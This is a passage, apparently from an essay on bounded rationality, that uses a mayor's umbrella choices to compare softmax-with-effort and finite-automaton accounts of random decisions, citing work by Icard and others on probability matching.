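Whether a random choice counts as a mistake depends on which model is right, though the choice may look the same in all of them. For example, a mayor might leave the umbrella at home on 5% of the mornings after a sunny day and get wet.

If the noise reflects changing tastes, the mayor may have felt like walking in the rain and made no mistake. If it reflects misjudged values, the mayor made a mistake and would have preferred the other choice. If the 5% comes from many mayors with fixed but different tastes, each one would make the same choice every time, which we can check by watching the same person repeatedly.

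On the default view, getting wet is a mistake in the sense that the mayor would have avoided it if thinking took no effort. But the policy that allowed it was still the best one after accounting for effort. With β = 3, accepting the 5% risk saves 0.064 in effort and loses 0.047 in payoff, a net gain of less than 0.02 on each of these mornings. The claim that the policy was best therefore depends on the exact weight given to effort, which is usually not measured.

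The automaton also gets wet, on half of all second rainy days, but in its case this is because its random switch is part of the best rule that fits in two states. Icard judges such rules by how well an agent does with the resources it has, so a rule can be rational even if the mayor doesn't know why it works. Probability matching has been reassessed in a similar way. Davis reports that Eberhardt and Danks argued it has no rational justification for an agent without limits, and that Icard later showed certain limits on memory can make it better than always choosing the most likely answer.

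The two views also suggest different remedies. Raising all the payoffs in the same proportion would make the softmax mayor more careful after sunny days but would not change the automaton's best rule. Making the automaton more consistent would lower its payoff from 3/4 to 2/3, while giving it one more memory state would raise its payoff to 1.
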